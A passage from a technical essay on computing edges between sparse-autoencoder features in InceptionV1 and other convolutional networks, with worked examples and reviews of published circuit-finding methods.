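| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0.5) | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0.5) | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.2, 0.7) | 0.26 | 0.7 |

The first feature excites the later one, the second inhibits it, and the third excites it weakly. (A ReLU on the layer's output would set the −1 and the −0.2 to zero before they reached the later encoder.) As a check, suppose feature 1 has activity 2 and feature 3 has activity 1. Leaving out the biases, the weights give a total of $2\times1.1+0.26=2.46$. Computing through the neurons gives the same total: the earlier activation vector is $(2.6,0.8)$, the convolution turns it into $(1.8,1.7)$, and the encoder computes $0.8\times1.8+0.6\times1.7=2.46$.

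It is quicker to compute all three weights by first multiplying the encoder vector by $W$, which gives $(1.1,-0.5)$, and then taking the dot product with each decoder vector. Since $d_3=0.6\,d_1+0.8\,d_2$, the third weight must be $0.6\times1.1-0.8\times0.5=0.26$. The layer has only two neurons, so two of the weights determine the third, whether or not the third does anything useful.

### Projecting between two decoder vectors

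Liu and Deng note that earlier work usually identifies a feature with its decoder vector alone. Anyone who does so will probably use decoder vectors at both ends of the edge:

$$U_{ji}(\delta)=d'_j\cdot W(\delta)\,d_i.$$

$U_{ji}$ measures how far the convolution's response to the earlier feature points along the later feature's decoder vector, not whether that response activates the later feature.

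The last column of the table above shows how much the weights can change when the later feature's decoder vector is used instead of its encoder vector. The second weight changes sign, and the third goes from the smallest in size to the largest. This toy example uses a decoder vector of $(0,1)$, which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the encoder vector, slightly higher than the median of 0.5 that Nanda found in his replication on a language model. The dot product of the two vectors is also 0.6 rather than 1, but lengthening the encoder vector to correct this would multiply all three encoder weights by the same factor and leave their signs and order unchanged.

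The error is systematic when two later features have similar decoder vectors. Suppose the later dictionary contains the two features from the original example, and the layer's response to some earlier feature is exactly $d_2$. The decoder projection gives that earlier feature a weight of 0.8 to feature 1, while the encoder projection correctly gives 0. Bricken and colleagues describe three such features in a transformer, for different sorts of base64 text (binary data written as ordinary characters). Projecting onto their similar decoder vectors would make the incoming edges of all three look much more alike than they are.

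Encoder vectors also have drawbacks. Separating similar features can require long vectors. In the example, $e_1$ has length $\tfrac53$, so it multiplies any stray activity in its direction by $\tfrac53$. Encoder vectors can also be hard to interpret visually. *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* (2026) displays as pictures the encoder weights of an ordinary 64-feature SAE trained on images of digits. The pictures are noisy and show little structure, which the paper attributes to the encoder only having to produce activities that the decoder can turn back into the image. It may therefore help to visualize a later feature with its decoder vector, while still computing its incoming weights with its encoder vector.

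The two projections agree if the SAE's encoder and decoder are tied, because then $e'_j=d'_j$. If the two vectors share a direction but differ in length, each later feature's incoming weights differ only by a common positive factor. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) ties them so that each feature is a single direction, although this may worsen reconstruction. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, also ties them, for TopK dictionaries on mixed4a to mixed4e, mainly to reduce the number of features that never activate. Bozoukov notes that features can replace neurons in the 2020 edge formula, and with these dictionaries the encoder and decoder vectors are the same, so either can be used. Tied features can still overlap, however. A tied encoder reads each feature along that feature's decoder vector and can't tilt away from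 a similar one, so it has to rely on its bias or the TopK rule to suppress the false reading.

### Adding up InceptionV1's branches

A block of InceptionV1 contains several convolutions, so we need to put $W(\delta)$ together from its parts. An encoder vector for the whole of mixed3b has 480 entries, which split into pieces of 128, 192, 96 and 64 for the four branches. Each branch takes all of mixed3a as its input, so the edge is a sum over branches:

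$$V_{ji}(\delta)=\sum_{r}e'_{j,r}\cdot E_r(\delta)\,d_i.$$

Here $e'_{j,r}$ is the part of the encoder vector for branch $r$, and $E_r(\delta)$ is that branch's expanded weight, with any bottleneck multiplied out as before.

The grids have different sizes, so we line them up by their centres. The 1x1 branch contributes only to the middle entry, the 3x3 branch to the middle nine, and the 5x5 branch to all 25. The outer ring of 16 entries therefore comes only from the 5x5 branch, which supplies 96 of the 480 neurons. If a later feature's encoder vector has small values on those 96 neurons, its outer ring will be almost empty because of the architecture.

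The pooling branch does not fit into the formula, because taking a maximum is not linear. One option is to copy its weight to all nine positions of the pooling window, as *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* does for neurons. This gives the right total if a channel is active at only one of the nine positions. Another option is to give each position a ninth of the weight, as if the branch took an average, which is right if the channel is equally active everywhere. Features add a further problem. The network takes the maximum separately for each neuron, so the maxima for different neurons may come from different positions, and the vector that leaves the pooling step may not match any vector that entered it. It seems best to report the pooling branch's share of an edge separately.

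We can compute these weights without building the matrices by hand by applying the gradient method for expanded weights to the later encoder's total at one position. The gradient with respect to mixed3a is a vector of 256 numbers at each of the 25 offsets, and the dot product of each vector with a decoder vector gives one weight in the grid. We need only one gradient per later feature, however many earlier features there are. *Visualizing Weights* points out that the method also works when we don't know how the model's code stores the weights.

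### Dictionaries trained on one branch

The dictionaries behind Gorton's main results cover the 3x3 branch of mixed3a and the 5x5 branch of mixed3b. Training on one branch saves computing time, and Gorton initially expected each feature to sit mostly in the branch with the most suitable kernel size. But an edge between these dictionaries covers only a tenth of the neuron pairs between the two layers, because the sender's decoder vector covers 128 of mixed3a's 256 neurons and the receiver's encoder vector covers 96 of mixed3b's 480.

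The effect shows up in the worked example if we treat the first neuron of each layer as one branch and the second neuron as another. The weight from feature 3 is a sum of four parts:

$$\underbrace{0.8\times1\times0.6}_{0.48}\;+\;\underbrace{0.8\times(-1)\times0.8}_{-0.64}\;+\;\underbrace{0.6\times0.5\times0.6}_{0.18}\;+\;\underbrace{0.6\times0.5\times0.8}_{0.24}\;=\;0.26.$$

Only the first part stays within the first branch of both layers. A calculation from that branch alone would give 0.48, overestimating the connection by almost a factor of two. In other cases, the sign would also be wrong.

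Gorton later trained SAEs on the whole of mixed3b and found that features don't keep to one branch, so the missing parts can't be assumed to be zero. The most specialized feature was only about 80% on the 5x5 branch, others had almost nothing there, and many seemed spread across branches. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated, so an edge into a curve feature probably loses less than most. Bozoukov trained on whole layers for this reason and found that many animal-part features in mixed4d have roughly 40% to 60% of their strength on the 5x5 branch.

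Gorton points out that features found on single branches remain valid, but that a single-branch dictionary misses features spread over several branches. The resulting circuit lacks some nodes and, more seriously, even its correctly identified features have incomplete edges. The grid of weights does not show how much is missing.

### Batch normalization and skip paths

InceptionV1 predates batch normalization, but most later convolutional networks use it. During training, it rescales each channel using the mean and spread of its values over a batch of images. Once training has finished, the network uses fixed values for these, so the operation on channel $k$ becomes

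$$y_k\;\mapsto\;\gamma_k\,\frac{y_k-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}+\beta_k,$$

where $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the stored mean and spread, and $\gamma_k$ and $\beta_k$ are learned. This is linear apart from a constant, so we can fold it into the convolution before it by multiplying row $k$ of every $W(\delta)$ by $\gamma_k/\sigma_k$ and replacing the bias $a_k$ with $\gamma_k(a_k-\mu_k)/\sigma_k+\beta_k$. The formula for $V_{ji}$ then applies to the folded weights.

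Leaving this step out can change an edge's sign, since each channel has its own factor. In the worked example, suppose that batch normalization multiplies the first later neuron by 0.5 and the second by 2. Multiplying the encoder vector by the folded matrix gives $(1.0,0.2)$ where it used to give $(1.1,-0.5)$. The second feature, which seemed to inhibit the later one, now slightly excites it. (The normalization step before mixed3a in InceptionV1 is of a different kind. It divides each neuron's activity by an amount that depends on the activity of neighbouring channels, so there is no fixed factor to fold in.)

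A residual network adds each block's input to its output, so information can skip past the block's convolutions. If we treat the block as linear and write $W(\delta)$ for its multiplied-out weights, then

$$y(p)=x(p)+a+\sum_{\delta}W(\delta)\,x(p+\delta),$$

and the edge gains a term at the central offset:

$$V_{ji}(\delta)=e'_j\cdot W(\delta)\,d_i+\begin{cases}e'_j\cdot d_i&\text{if }\delta=0,\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

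Blocks that change the number of channels or the resolution usually apply a 1x1 convolution $P$ on the skip path. The extra term is then $e'_j\cdot P\,d_i$.

Adding a skip path to the worked example contributes extra terms of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.96, which bring the weights to 1.9, 0.1 and 1.22. The third edge is now large mainly because the later encoder points in nearly the same direction as $d_3$, so the block passes that feature along without computing anything. In a real residual network, many of the largest edges may be copies of this kind. Listing the skip term and the convolution term separately therefore helps when studying how the network builds new features.

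The number of routes grows when the two dictionaries are several blocks apart. For two blocks with weights $W_1$ and $W_2$, leaving out the offsets and biases, the combined map is

$$(I+W_2)(I+W_1)=I+W_1+W_2+W_2W_1.$$

Across two blocks, the weight of an edge is the sum of the contributions from four routes: through neither block, through the first, through the second, and through both. Ten blocks give $2^{10}=1{,}024$ routes. Their contributions can cancel, so the total can be small even when some routes are strong.

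### Comparing the sizes of edges

To choose which edges to look at, we usually rank them by size. Before doing so we have to settle the units. Doubling $d_i$ and halving $f_i$ leaves an SAE's reconstruction unchanged, but it doubles every weight $V_{ji}$ that leaves the feature. Holding decoder vectors at length one, as Bricken and colleagues do, removes this ambiguity. Gorton let the lengths vary and multiplied each feature's activity by the length of its decoder vector. The weight that goes with these rescaled activities is

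$$\hat V_{ji}(\delta)=\frac{\lVert d'_j\rVert}{\lVert d_i\rVert}\,V_{ji}(\delta).$$

Using the raw $V_{ji}$ with the rescaled activities would count the sender's length twice.

Even with fixed units, ranking by weight doesn't account for how active the earlier feature is, as is also true for neurons. The table below uses the three weights from the worked example with made-up activity levels, and assumes that a feature always has the same strength when it is active.

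| Earlier feature | Weight | Share of positions where active | Activity when active | Contribution when active | Average contribution | Standard deviation of contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.1% | 2 | 2.2 | 0.002 | 0.070 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 100% | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 5% | 1 | 0.26 | 0.013 | 0.057 |

Ranking the features by weight gives the order 1, 2, 3, while ranking them by the size of their average contribution gives 2, 3, 1. But feature 2 contributes the same amount everywhere, so it acts like a bias and can't explain why the later feature is active in some places and not others. Ranking by the standard deviation of the contribution (the weight's size times the standard deviation of the activity) accounts for this and gives 1, 3, 2. I think this last ranking is usually the most useful for explaining a circuit, though it would still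 rank a rare but decisive input low.

Each activity-based ranking needs data, so it loses some of the independence from particular images that made weights attractive. It also depends on which positions we sample. Gorton trained on positions chosen in proportion to the size of their activation vectors, and Bozoukov used the ten positions in each image with the largest vectors. Both choices are reasonable because much of a typical image is background, but average activities measured on such samples would overstate how active many features are over a whole image. Average activities also don't show whether two features are ever active close enough together for the edge between them to matter.

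The circuits researchers ranked kernels by their L2 norm, which reduces the grid to a single number but ignores signs. A kernel with a 1 next to a −1 has a norm of about 1.41, but if the earlier feature is equally active at both positions, the two contributions cancel. The same kernel has a strong effect at the edge of a region where the earlier feature is active. Whether it should rank high depends on how smoothly that feature's activity varies across the image.

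### The number of pairs

Between mixed3a and mixed3b there are $256\times480=122{,}880$ pairs of neurons. Gorton's dictionaries for these blocks have eight times as many features as there are neurons in the branch they cover. Dictionaries of the same proportions on the two whole blocks would have 2,048 and 3,840 features, and so

$$2{,}048\times3{,}840=7{,}864{,}320$$

pairs. This is 64 times as many, since both sides grow by a factor of eight. At ten seconds per grid, looking at every pair once would take about two and a half years without a break. Bozoukov's dictionaries are sixteenfold, which multiplies the number of pairs by 256.

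The growth is even larger if we count individual weights. A neuron in the 1x1 branch has one number per input and a neuron in the 3x3 branch has nine, but a feature that draws on all four branches has 25. If we count one number per pair for the pooling branch, the expanded weights between the neurons of the two blocks contain about 1.1 million numbers. The feature-to-feature weights contain about 197 million, or 178 times as many.

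These extra numbers add no information about the network, since they come from the same convolution weights and the two dictionaries. At any one offset, the 2,048 weights into a later feature all follow from the 256 numbers we get by multiplying its encoder vector by $W(\delta)$. This is also why the third weight in the worked example followed from the first two.

On a particular image, far fewer of the weights are used. With a TopK dictionary that allows 32 active features per position, like Bozoukov's, a 5x5 window contains at most $32\times25=800$ nonzero feature activities, so each later feature's total is a sum of at most 800 nonzero terms, plus the bias and the error. The full table of weights covers every combination that could occur, so reading circuits from weights alone requires some way to discard most of it.

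## Feature circuits drawn in InceptionV1 and other convolutional networks

Only two published circuits seem to connect dictionary features across the layers of a convolutional network, and both are in InceptionV1. Gorton drew one between the last two blocks, and Bozoukov drew the other through the middle of the network. Other researchers have used different methods to link neurons or clusters of activations in convolutional networks. These methods avoid some of the problems of dictionary features but have other problems.

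### Dictionaries for the first five layers

Gorton trained a separate SAE on each of the five early layers that the circuits researchers had catalogued. The expansion factor in the table is the number of features per neuron.

| Layer | Part covered | Neurons | Expansion factor | Features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| conv2d0 | all | 64 | 2 | 128 |
| conv2d1 | all | 64 | 4 | 256 |
| conv2d2 | all | 192 | 4 | 768 |
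| mixed3a | 3x3 branch | 128 | 8 | 1,024 |
| mixed3b | 5x5 branch | 96 | 8 | 768 |

She trained each SAE on 5 billion vectors, including repeats, by making about 500 passes over a shuffled set with ten vectors from each ImageNet training image. To label a feature, she looked at an optimized image and at photographs drawn at random from ten equal intervals of the feature's activity, not only the highest.

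Gorton showed that these dictionaries can supply better nodes for circuits, though she drew no circuits with them. Circuits researchers had been unable to categorize neuron 44 of conv2d1. The SAE splits it into features for brightness gradients of various orientations, colour contrast and more complex edge patterns. Neuron 376 of mixed3b responds to boundaries with a preference for fur on one side, and the SAE appears to split it into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one in the same orientation. Gorton presents these as examples from a very early report and doesn't claim to have shown the trend systematically.

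Gorton's most informative example for circuits is neuron 359 of mixed3b, which responds to curves in two very different orientations. Three features account for most of its response, one for each curve and a third that still responds to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the SAE, so she trained two more SAEs with a stronger sparsity penalty. As the penalty rose, the maximum activity of the double-curve feature fell and that of the two single-curve features grew, which supports her suspicion. The nodes of a feature circuit therefore depend partly on a training setting, since a diagram drawn with the weaker penalty would include a double-curve node whose maximum activity is lower under the stronger penalty.

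The neuron's weights could provide a further check. Its positive weights from early curve detectors presumably trace two different arcs. If the split is right, projecting these weights onto the encoder vector of one curve feature should leave mostly one arc. Gorton didn't report this comparison. Feature-to-feature weights in this network would probably be simplest to compute first between conv2d1 and conv2d2, because both dictionaries cover their whole layer and only a 3x3 convolution and its ReLU separate them. There are $256\times768=196{,}608$ grids between these layers, far fewer than between the later blocks.

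In preliminary experiments on later blocks, Gorton found that features in mixed4e spread over branches much as they do in mixed3b. In mixed5b, a small fraction sit almost entirely on the 5x5 branch and most are more distributed. She left out negative entries when measuring this spread, so a feature that scores 80% on one branch may still have negative entries on the others, which an edge calculation would have to include.

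Anyone computing circuits in this network should also check for an error that Gorton found in the popular PyTorch port of InceptionV1 in the Lucent library. The port handled the normalization layers slightly differently from the original, which changed the model's behaviour significantly. These layers have no learned weights, so comparing the weights of the two versions would not reveal the error.

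### Circuits in the later blocks

Gorton published her circuit in a blog post, *Interpretable Features and Circuits in InceptionV1's Mixed5b* (2024). According to Bozoukov, she found interpretable features in polysemantic neurons of mixed5b and a circuit from mixed5a to mixed5b. Bozoukov mentions the circuit in one sentence, without describing its nodes, how Gorton measured the edges or whether she tested them. The location is interesting because mixed5b is where polysemanticity had seemed worst and where kernels had lost their structure to horizontal bands.

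In a five-page workshop paper, Bozoukov studied whether InceptionV1's branches specialize in certain kinds of feature. He trained each of his dictionaries on about a billion activation vectors and drew a circuit spanning mixed4b to mixed4d. The circuit is part of his evidence that branch specialization carries over from one block to the next.

The diagram has six features. Two in mixed4b respond to animals, one to those facing left and the other to those facing right. Both feed a feature in mixed4c, which the caption describes as a detector of animal faces. That feature feeds three in mixed4d, one for dogs with fluffy white fur and two for dogs' legs. Bozoukov reports that all six draw more on neurons in the 5x5 branch than on those in any other branch. For the mixed4c feature, that branch's share is around 40%.

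This resembles the dog-head circuit that Olah and colleagues found with neurons, but they could point to the sign of each weight. Bozoukov doesn't report the sign or size of any edge, how many candidate edges he considered, or any test of whether removing a feature changes the ones after it. With sixteen features per neuron, mixed4b and mixed4c have 8,192 features each and mixed4d has 8,448, so the diagram shows five of about 136 million possible edges between neighbouring blocks.

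The labels are also uncertain. In the main text, Bozoukov describes the mixed4c feature as responding to animals near the bottom of the image, which is different from responding to animal faces. He says that optimized images for these blocks tend to be very abstract, so he relies on photographs that activate the features at various levels to interpret them. The feature's link to dogs' legs would need a different explanation if it mostly responds to position than if it responds to faces.

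Bozoukov also compares two-dimensional maps of the decoder vectors from the 5x5 branches of mixed4b and mixed4c. In both maps, the animal features form a ring around the others. This is some evidence that the two blocks organize similar features in similar ways, but two layers could have similar maps even if no feature in one drives its counterpart in the other. He suggests that something like copying may connect the two blocks. If the network copies a feature in place, its grid of projected weights should have a strong positive entry at the centre and little elsewhere.

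### Projection or ablation

Bozoukov describes two ways to find edges between features but doesn't say which one he used for the diagram. The diagram's meaning depends heavily on that choice.

One is the 2020 edge formula with features in place of neurons. He doesn't explain how he would combine a block's branches or handle its pooling step.

The other works on a particular image. Bozoukov finds the activation vector most closely related to the earlier feature, ablates it, and looks for the activation vector in the next layer that changes the most. He then picks the later feature with the highest cosine similarity to that vector. If $p$ is the position of the ablated vector, and $y(q)$ and $y^{(p)}(q)$ are the next layer's vectors at position $q$ before and after the ablation, the procedure selects

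$$q^*=\arg\max_q\lVert y(q)-y^{(p)}(q)\rVert,\qquad j^*=\arg\max_j\cos\big(v,\,d'_j\big).$$

His description leaves unclear whether $v$ is the activation vector $y(q^*)$ or the change $y(q^*)-y^{(p)}(q^*)$, and the choice can affect which feature is selected. Suppose $d'_1$ and $d'_2$ are perpendicular unit vectors, and the ablation changes $y(q^*)$ from $3d'_1+d'_2$ to $3d'_1$. The original vector has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with $d'_1$ and 0.32 with $d'_2$, so matching on it would select feature 1, which the ablation didn't change. Matching on the change would correctly select feature 2.

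Even the better version deletes a whole activation vector at the earlier layer, which removes up to 32 active features and the reconstruction error, any of which could have caused the change. A photograph of a dog will often activate features for its orientation, face and legs together, so ablation could link features that merely occur together. Projection would give them a large edge only if the weights connect them. If Bozoukov used ablation, the path from animal orientation to dog parts may mostly reflect that these features occur together in dog photographs.

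Ablation has an advantage, though, because the image passes through every ReLU and pooling step that the projection leaves out. To keep this while isolating one feature, we could subtract only $f_i\,d_i$, as Bricken and colleagues did in their transformer, and record how much each later feature's activity changes. This would give edges with signs and sizes instead of a single winner per image. With a TopK dictionary, some changes would still be indirect, since weakening one later feature can let another into the top 32.

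### Concepts found by clustering

In *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024) replace neurons with directions found by clustering instead of dictionary learning. To build the graph for a class, they take 50 images of that class and divide each into regions based on the network's activations, starting from the last layer and subdividing the regions as they move to earlier layers. They then run each region through the network separately, with everything outside it set to zero, and cluster the resulting activations. Each cluster's centroid, its average activation vector, becomes a node.

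To measure an edge, they first train a linear classifier to distinguish the earlier concept's regions from random images, and take the direction $c$ in which the classifier's score rises fastest. Then they check whether a small step along $c$ would bring the later layer's activation closer to the later concept's centroid $q$. If $g$ is the part of the network between the two layers, $z$ the earlier layer's activation for a given region, and $M$ the set of regions belonging to the later concept, the edge is

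$$\frac{1}{|M|}\,\Big|\Big\{z\in M:\;-\nabla_z\lVert g(z)-q\rVert\cdot c>0\Big\}\Big|.$$

(The published formula lacks the minus sign, but its explanation requires it.) The edge is therefore the share of the later concept's regions that the step would help. Kowal and colleagues repeat this with different random images and discard edges that are not statistically significant.

This method includes the nonlinearities and works between layers that are far apart, but it discards information that a feature-to-feature weight would keep. A concept that helps every region by a tiny amount scores 1, while one that strongly helps 60% of them and hurts the rest scores 0.6. The graph has no kernel offsets, so it can't show that windows matter when they are above wheels. Each graph's nodes also come from a single class, so nothing establishes that a wheel found in the tow truck graph and a wheel found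 in the fire truck graph are the same direction.

The choice of $c$ is also questionable because a classifier's direction is used to read a concept. Encoder vectors are wrong at the sending end of an edge for the same reason. The classifier's direction may often be close to the direction in which the concept changes the activation, but Kowal and colleagues don't distinguish the two.

One example graphs the class "jay" in GoogLeNet, another name for InceptionV1, and connects concepts in conv2d2, mixed4c and mixed5b. Colours and bird parts in conv2d2 contribute to bird parts in mixed4c. Two bird concepts in mixed5b, one for blue jays and one for other kinds of jay, then draw on bird parts, background and a tree branch. The background concepts in mixed5b draw only on background concepts from mixed4c, such as the branch and green leaves. This graph makes the later blocks easier to understand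 than the kernels of individual neurons did, partly because it is restricted to one class.

Kowal and colleagues tested their method on several convolutional networks and transformers. When they subtracted one concept direction at each of four layers, accuracy averaged over 50 classes fell faster than when they subtracted random directions. This shows that the nodes matter, but a random direction is an easy baseline to beat because it usually has little to do with any image.

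To test the edges, they averaged the strengths along all paths from a concept to the class and compared the result with the class scores the network gives the concept's regions on their own. The two correlate positively in VGG16, a convolutional network, and in a vision transformer. However, they summed the class scores over a concept's regions rather than averaging them, so the size of the cluster affects the result. The comparison also tests whole paths, and a path can predict the class even if some of its edges are wrong. They report no experiment that removes an earlier concept and measures whether a particular later one weakens.

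The graphs seem useful for forming hypotheses about mistakes. When a ResNet50 classified a tricycle as a rickshaw, Kowal and colleagues compared the image's regions with the graphs for both classes. The wheel and handlebars matched tricycle concepts, while the collapsible hood and the background matched rickshaw concepts from the second of four layers onward. They suggest that the rickshaw matches may have caused the error. Suppressing the hood concept could test this.

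### Splitting a neuron by its inputs

In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) use a polysemantic neuron's incoming connections to separate its meanings. They assume that each meaning has its own circuit, and that a neuron has several meanings because several circuits share it.

For each of the 100 images that excite neuron $k$ most, they compute an attribution for every neuron $i$ in the layer below:

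$$R_i=A_i\,\frac{\partial A_k}{\partial A_i},$$

where $A_i$ is the activity of the earlier neuron and the derivative measures how sensitive neuron $k$ is to it. This gives one list of attributions per image. They then group the lists into two clusters and treat each cluster as a "virtual neuron". In the penultimate layer of ResNet50, a neuron that responds to both lipstick and wild boar splits cleanly, as does one that responds to white spots on dark round objects and on birds' wings.

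Suppose neuron $k$ has a weight of 1 from a fur neuron and 1 from a neuron for maze-like lines. A photograph of a dog might give these two neurons activities of 2 and 0, and a maze 0 and 2. If neuron $k$ is active and one convolution connects the layers, the attributions are (2, 0) for the dog and (0, 2) for the maze, so clustering separates them easily. The weights are still (1, 1) in both cases, because the method identifies which inputs were responsible on each image but does not divide the weights.

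The meanings still share every outgoing weight too, because the next layer receives one number from neuron $k$, whichever virtual neuron produced it.

Dreyer and colleagues judged the results with CLIP, a model that turns images into vectors so that similar images are close together. In ResNet101, their clusters separated dissimilar images better than clusters of the layer's activations did, and almost as well as clusters from DINOv2, a large vision model applied directly to the cropped images. They explain the advantage over activations using the example of a neuron that responds to vegetation on the horizon. Two such images can have different activation vectors because one also contains a boat and the other an aeroplane, but these objects don't change the attributions if they don't affect the neuron. The comparison uses only the images that activate each neuron most, and they acknowledge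 that CLIP is a substitute for human judgement. They don't link virtual neurons across several layers or test the clusters by removing the supposed inputs.

### Circuits of neurons found automatically

Other work keeps neurons as nodes and tries to automate the search for edges. Of this work, *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022) stays closest to the original weights. It scores convolution kernels by their importance to a chosen response inside the network and removes the less important ones, leaving a sparse set of routes that approximately preserves the response. The paper calls such a response a "feature", whether or not it comes from a dictionary. The remaining kernels can be used directly in a circuit diagram like those in *Curve Circuits*. In principle, the target could be the encoder vector of a dictionary feature, which would give a circuit from neurons to features.

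*Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* (Rajaram et al., 2024) starts from a few example images of a concept. According to *Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2025), the method multiplies activations by gradients to attribute effects across layers, and repeatedly refines the connections to produce one circuit for what the examples have in common. Kwon and colleagues object that it combines everything in one circuit and concentrates on what matters for the class.

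Their own method produces several circuits for one image. It starts from neurons whose activity on that image ranks in the top 1% over all images. To find the edges out of a neuron, they set it to zero, recompute the next layer and measure how much each neuron's activity falls there. They keep an edge if the fall is unusually large and the two neurons share enough of the images that excite them most. Repeating this from layer to layer yields a circuit for each starting neuron. In ResNet50, a photograph of a scoreboard gave 17 circuits, including ones for sky, flags and a clock. A circuit from a photograph of a peacock runs from neurons for broad areas of blue to neurons for blue scales and textured surfaces, then to neurons for blue decorative patterns.

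Requiring shared images makes these circuits easier to read but restricts what they can contain. Kwon and colleagues say that without this requirement, a large effect may connect neurons with unrelated meanings, and they treat such connections as spurious. But if zeroing one neuron lowers the other, the connection exists. The neurons may seem unrelated because one of them is polysemantic, or because the later one computes something new. A car detector built from windows and wheels might share too few top images with a detector of wheels on bicycles, prams and carts for the method to connect them. The method also discards every case where zeroing a neuron raises a later one, so it can't find the inhibition that makes a neuron in mixed3a respond to an absence of colour. It is therefore better at following a concept that persists through the network than at explaining how the network builds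 one.

### Later work with dictionaries

After the early-vision dictionaries, *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) looked for families of features within mixed3b. A crosscoder is a variant of the SAE that reconstructs several related activation vectors from one set of features. Gorton's version takes the activation at a point in an image and predicts the activations at the corresponding point in 32 transformed versions of the image (16 rotations and their mirror images). Each decoder vector has 32 blocks, one for each version. If rearranging the blocks of one feature's decoder vector produces another's, the two are the same feature in different orientations.

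Gorton compared features by their best match over all such rearrangements and found clusters that largely correspond to the families people had identified by hand, such as curves and boundaries. An ordinary SAE on the same layer gave less distinct clusters, and she reports that the families in mixed5b are also fuzzier. The method also shows each feature's symmetry. A line feature matches itself after half a turn, while a curve feature needs a full turn.

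Gorton draws no edges between layers here, but the families could make feature circuits much more manageable. If features in both layers came in complete families of 32, rotating and reflecting one pair of features would give 32 pairs with roughly equivalent grids of weights, and someone who had read one grid could skip the other 31. This would be the dictionary version of the equivariant circuit that Olah and colleagues found between curve detectors. The families would help less in later blocks, where many of the things detected usually appear one way up.

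In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) fine-tuned ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network, to recognize 70 families of aircraft, then trained an 8,192-feature SAE on its final stage. The features include landing gear, fuselage windows and the struts between a biplane's wings. Some are still mixed, such as one that responds mainly to the rear landing gear of Boeing 737s but also near the engines.

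Sharma connects features only to the classifier's output. Each experiment sets one feature to zero, either at its most active position or at all 49 positions, then decodes the result and runs the rest of the network. One control removes a random feature. Another passes the activations through the SAE without removing anything, which separates the feature's effect from the damage done by imperfect reconstruction. The same design could test a circuit between layers, such as Bozoukov's path, by measuring the next feature's activity instead of the class score. Sharma tested eight features, chosen to be recognizable and varied, and concludes that the information behind a prediction is often spread over several features and image regions.

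The most extensive feature circuits in vision come from transformers. In 2025, Kim, Kim and colleagues analysed about 6,600 SAE features across all layers of vision transformers. They also replaced the models' computations with connections between such features and extracted circuits small enough for a person to read. They report that these circuits are faithful to the original model. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total that carries information to later layers. Skip paths in ResNets do much the same, so a similar approach may be possible there, but nobody seems to have published a circuit between the dictionaries of two ResNet layers yet.

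## How nonlinearities between layers change the effect of a weight

The feature-to-feature weight is calculated as if only convolutions lay between the earlier feature and the later one. If that were true, the weight would give the exact effect of raising the earlier feature, whatever else the image contained. But InceptionV1 has several other operations in between, and some of them can reverse the sign of the effect.

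### What lies between two features

| Operation | Where it occurs | What its effect depends on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bottleneck ReLU | After the 1x1 convolutions that precede a 3x3 or 5x5 convolution | Whether the channel's total is positive |
| Output ReLU | After the last convolution in each branch | Whether the neuron's total is positive |
| Max pooling | In one branch of every block, and between some layers | Which position in the window has the largest value |
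| Local response normalization | Between conv2d2 and mixed3a | How active the neighbouring channels are |
| Threshold or TopK | In the later dictionary's encoder | The feature's own total and, with TopK, the totals of its rivals |

ReLUs are the most numerous nonlinearities. In mixed3b, Szegedy and colleagues put 32 bottleneck channels before the 5x5 convolution and 128 before the 3x3 convolution. A feature at one position of mixed3b can therefore depend on $32\times25+128\times9=1{,}952$ bottleneck ReLUs, followed by 480 output ReLUs.

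Besides the max pooling in the pooling branch, the network uses max pooling after mixed3b and mixed4e to halve the grid's resolution, so every connection from mixed3b to mixed4a passes through a pooling step. Neither published feature circuit crosses one of these steps. Removing the largest value in a pooling window lets the second-largest through. If a neuron has activity 1.0 at one position and 0.9 at another in the same window, the output is attributed entirely to the first, but removing the first lowers the output by only 0.1.

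Local response normalization replaces each activity $x_k$ with

$$\tilde x_k=\frac{x_k}{\big(\kappa+\alpha\sum_{l\,\text{near}\,k}x_l^2\big)^{\beta}},$$

where $\kappa$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fixed positive constants. A feature that adds activity to channel $l$ alone also weakens the channels next to it. An earlier feature can thus inhibit a later one through the normalization even if the weight between them is zero.

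The threshold in an ordinary encoder is less of a problem than TopK. It can hide a positive contribution when the later feature's total stays below zero, but it can't make that contribution reduce the feature's activity, as TopK can. Suppose that a dictionary allows one active feature, and that features A and B have totals of 2.0 and 1.8. An earlier feature then adds 0.3 to A and 0.6 to B. B's total is now 2.4 and A's is 2.3, so B becomes the active feature and A's activity falls from 2.0 to zero, even though the earlier feature has a positive weight to A. With 32 active features, as in Bozoukov's dictionaries, this can happen to any feature near the cutoff.

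### An inhibitory weight that excites

The previous worked example used a 1x1 convolution between two layers of two neurons each. The second feature in the earlier layer had a weight of −0.5 to the feature in the later layer, whose encoder vector is $e'=(0.8,0.6)$. We now add a ReLU to the two neurons after the convolution, still leaving out the biases.

If only the second feature is active, at strength 1, the convolution gives $(-1,0.5)$. The ReLU changes this to $(0,0.5)$, so the second feature raises the later feature's total to $0.6\times0.5=0.3$ despite having a negative weight.

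If the first feature is already active at strength 2, the neurons start at $(2,1)$ and the total is 2.2. Adding the second feature moves them to $(1,1.5)$ and lowers the total to 1.7. Both neurons stay positive, so this time the effect is exactly the −0.5 predicted from the weight. The table also shows an intermediate case.

| Activity of feature 1 | Total without feature 2 | Total with feature 2 at strength 1 | Effect of feature 2 |
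| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | +0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.45 | −0.1 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 1.7 | −0.5 |

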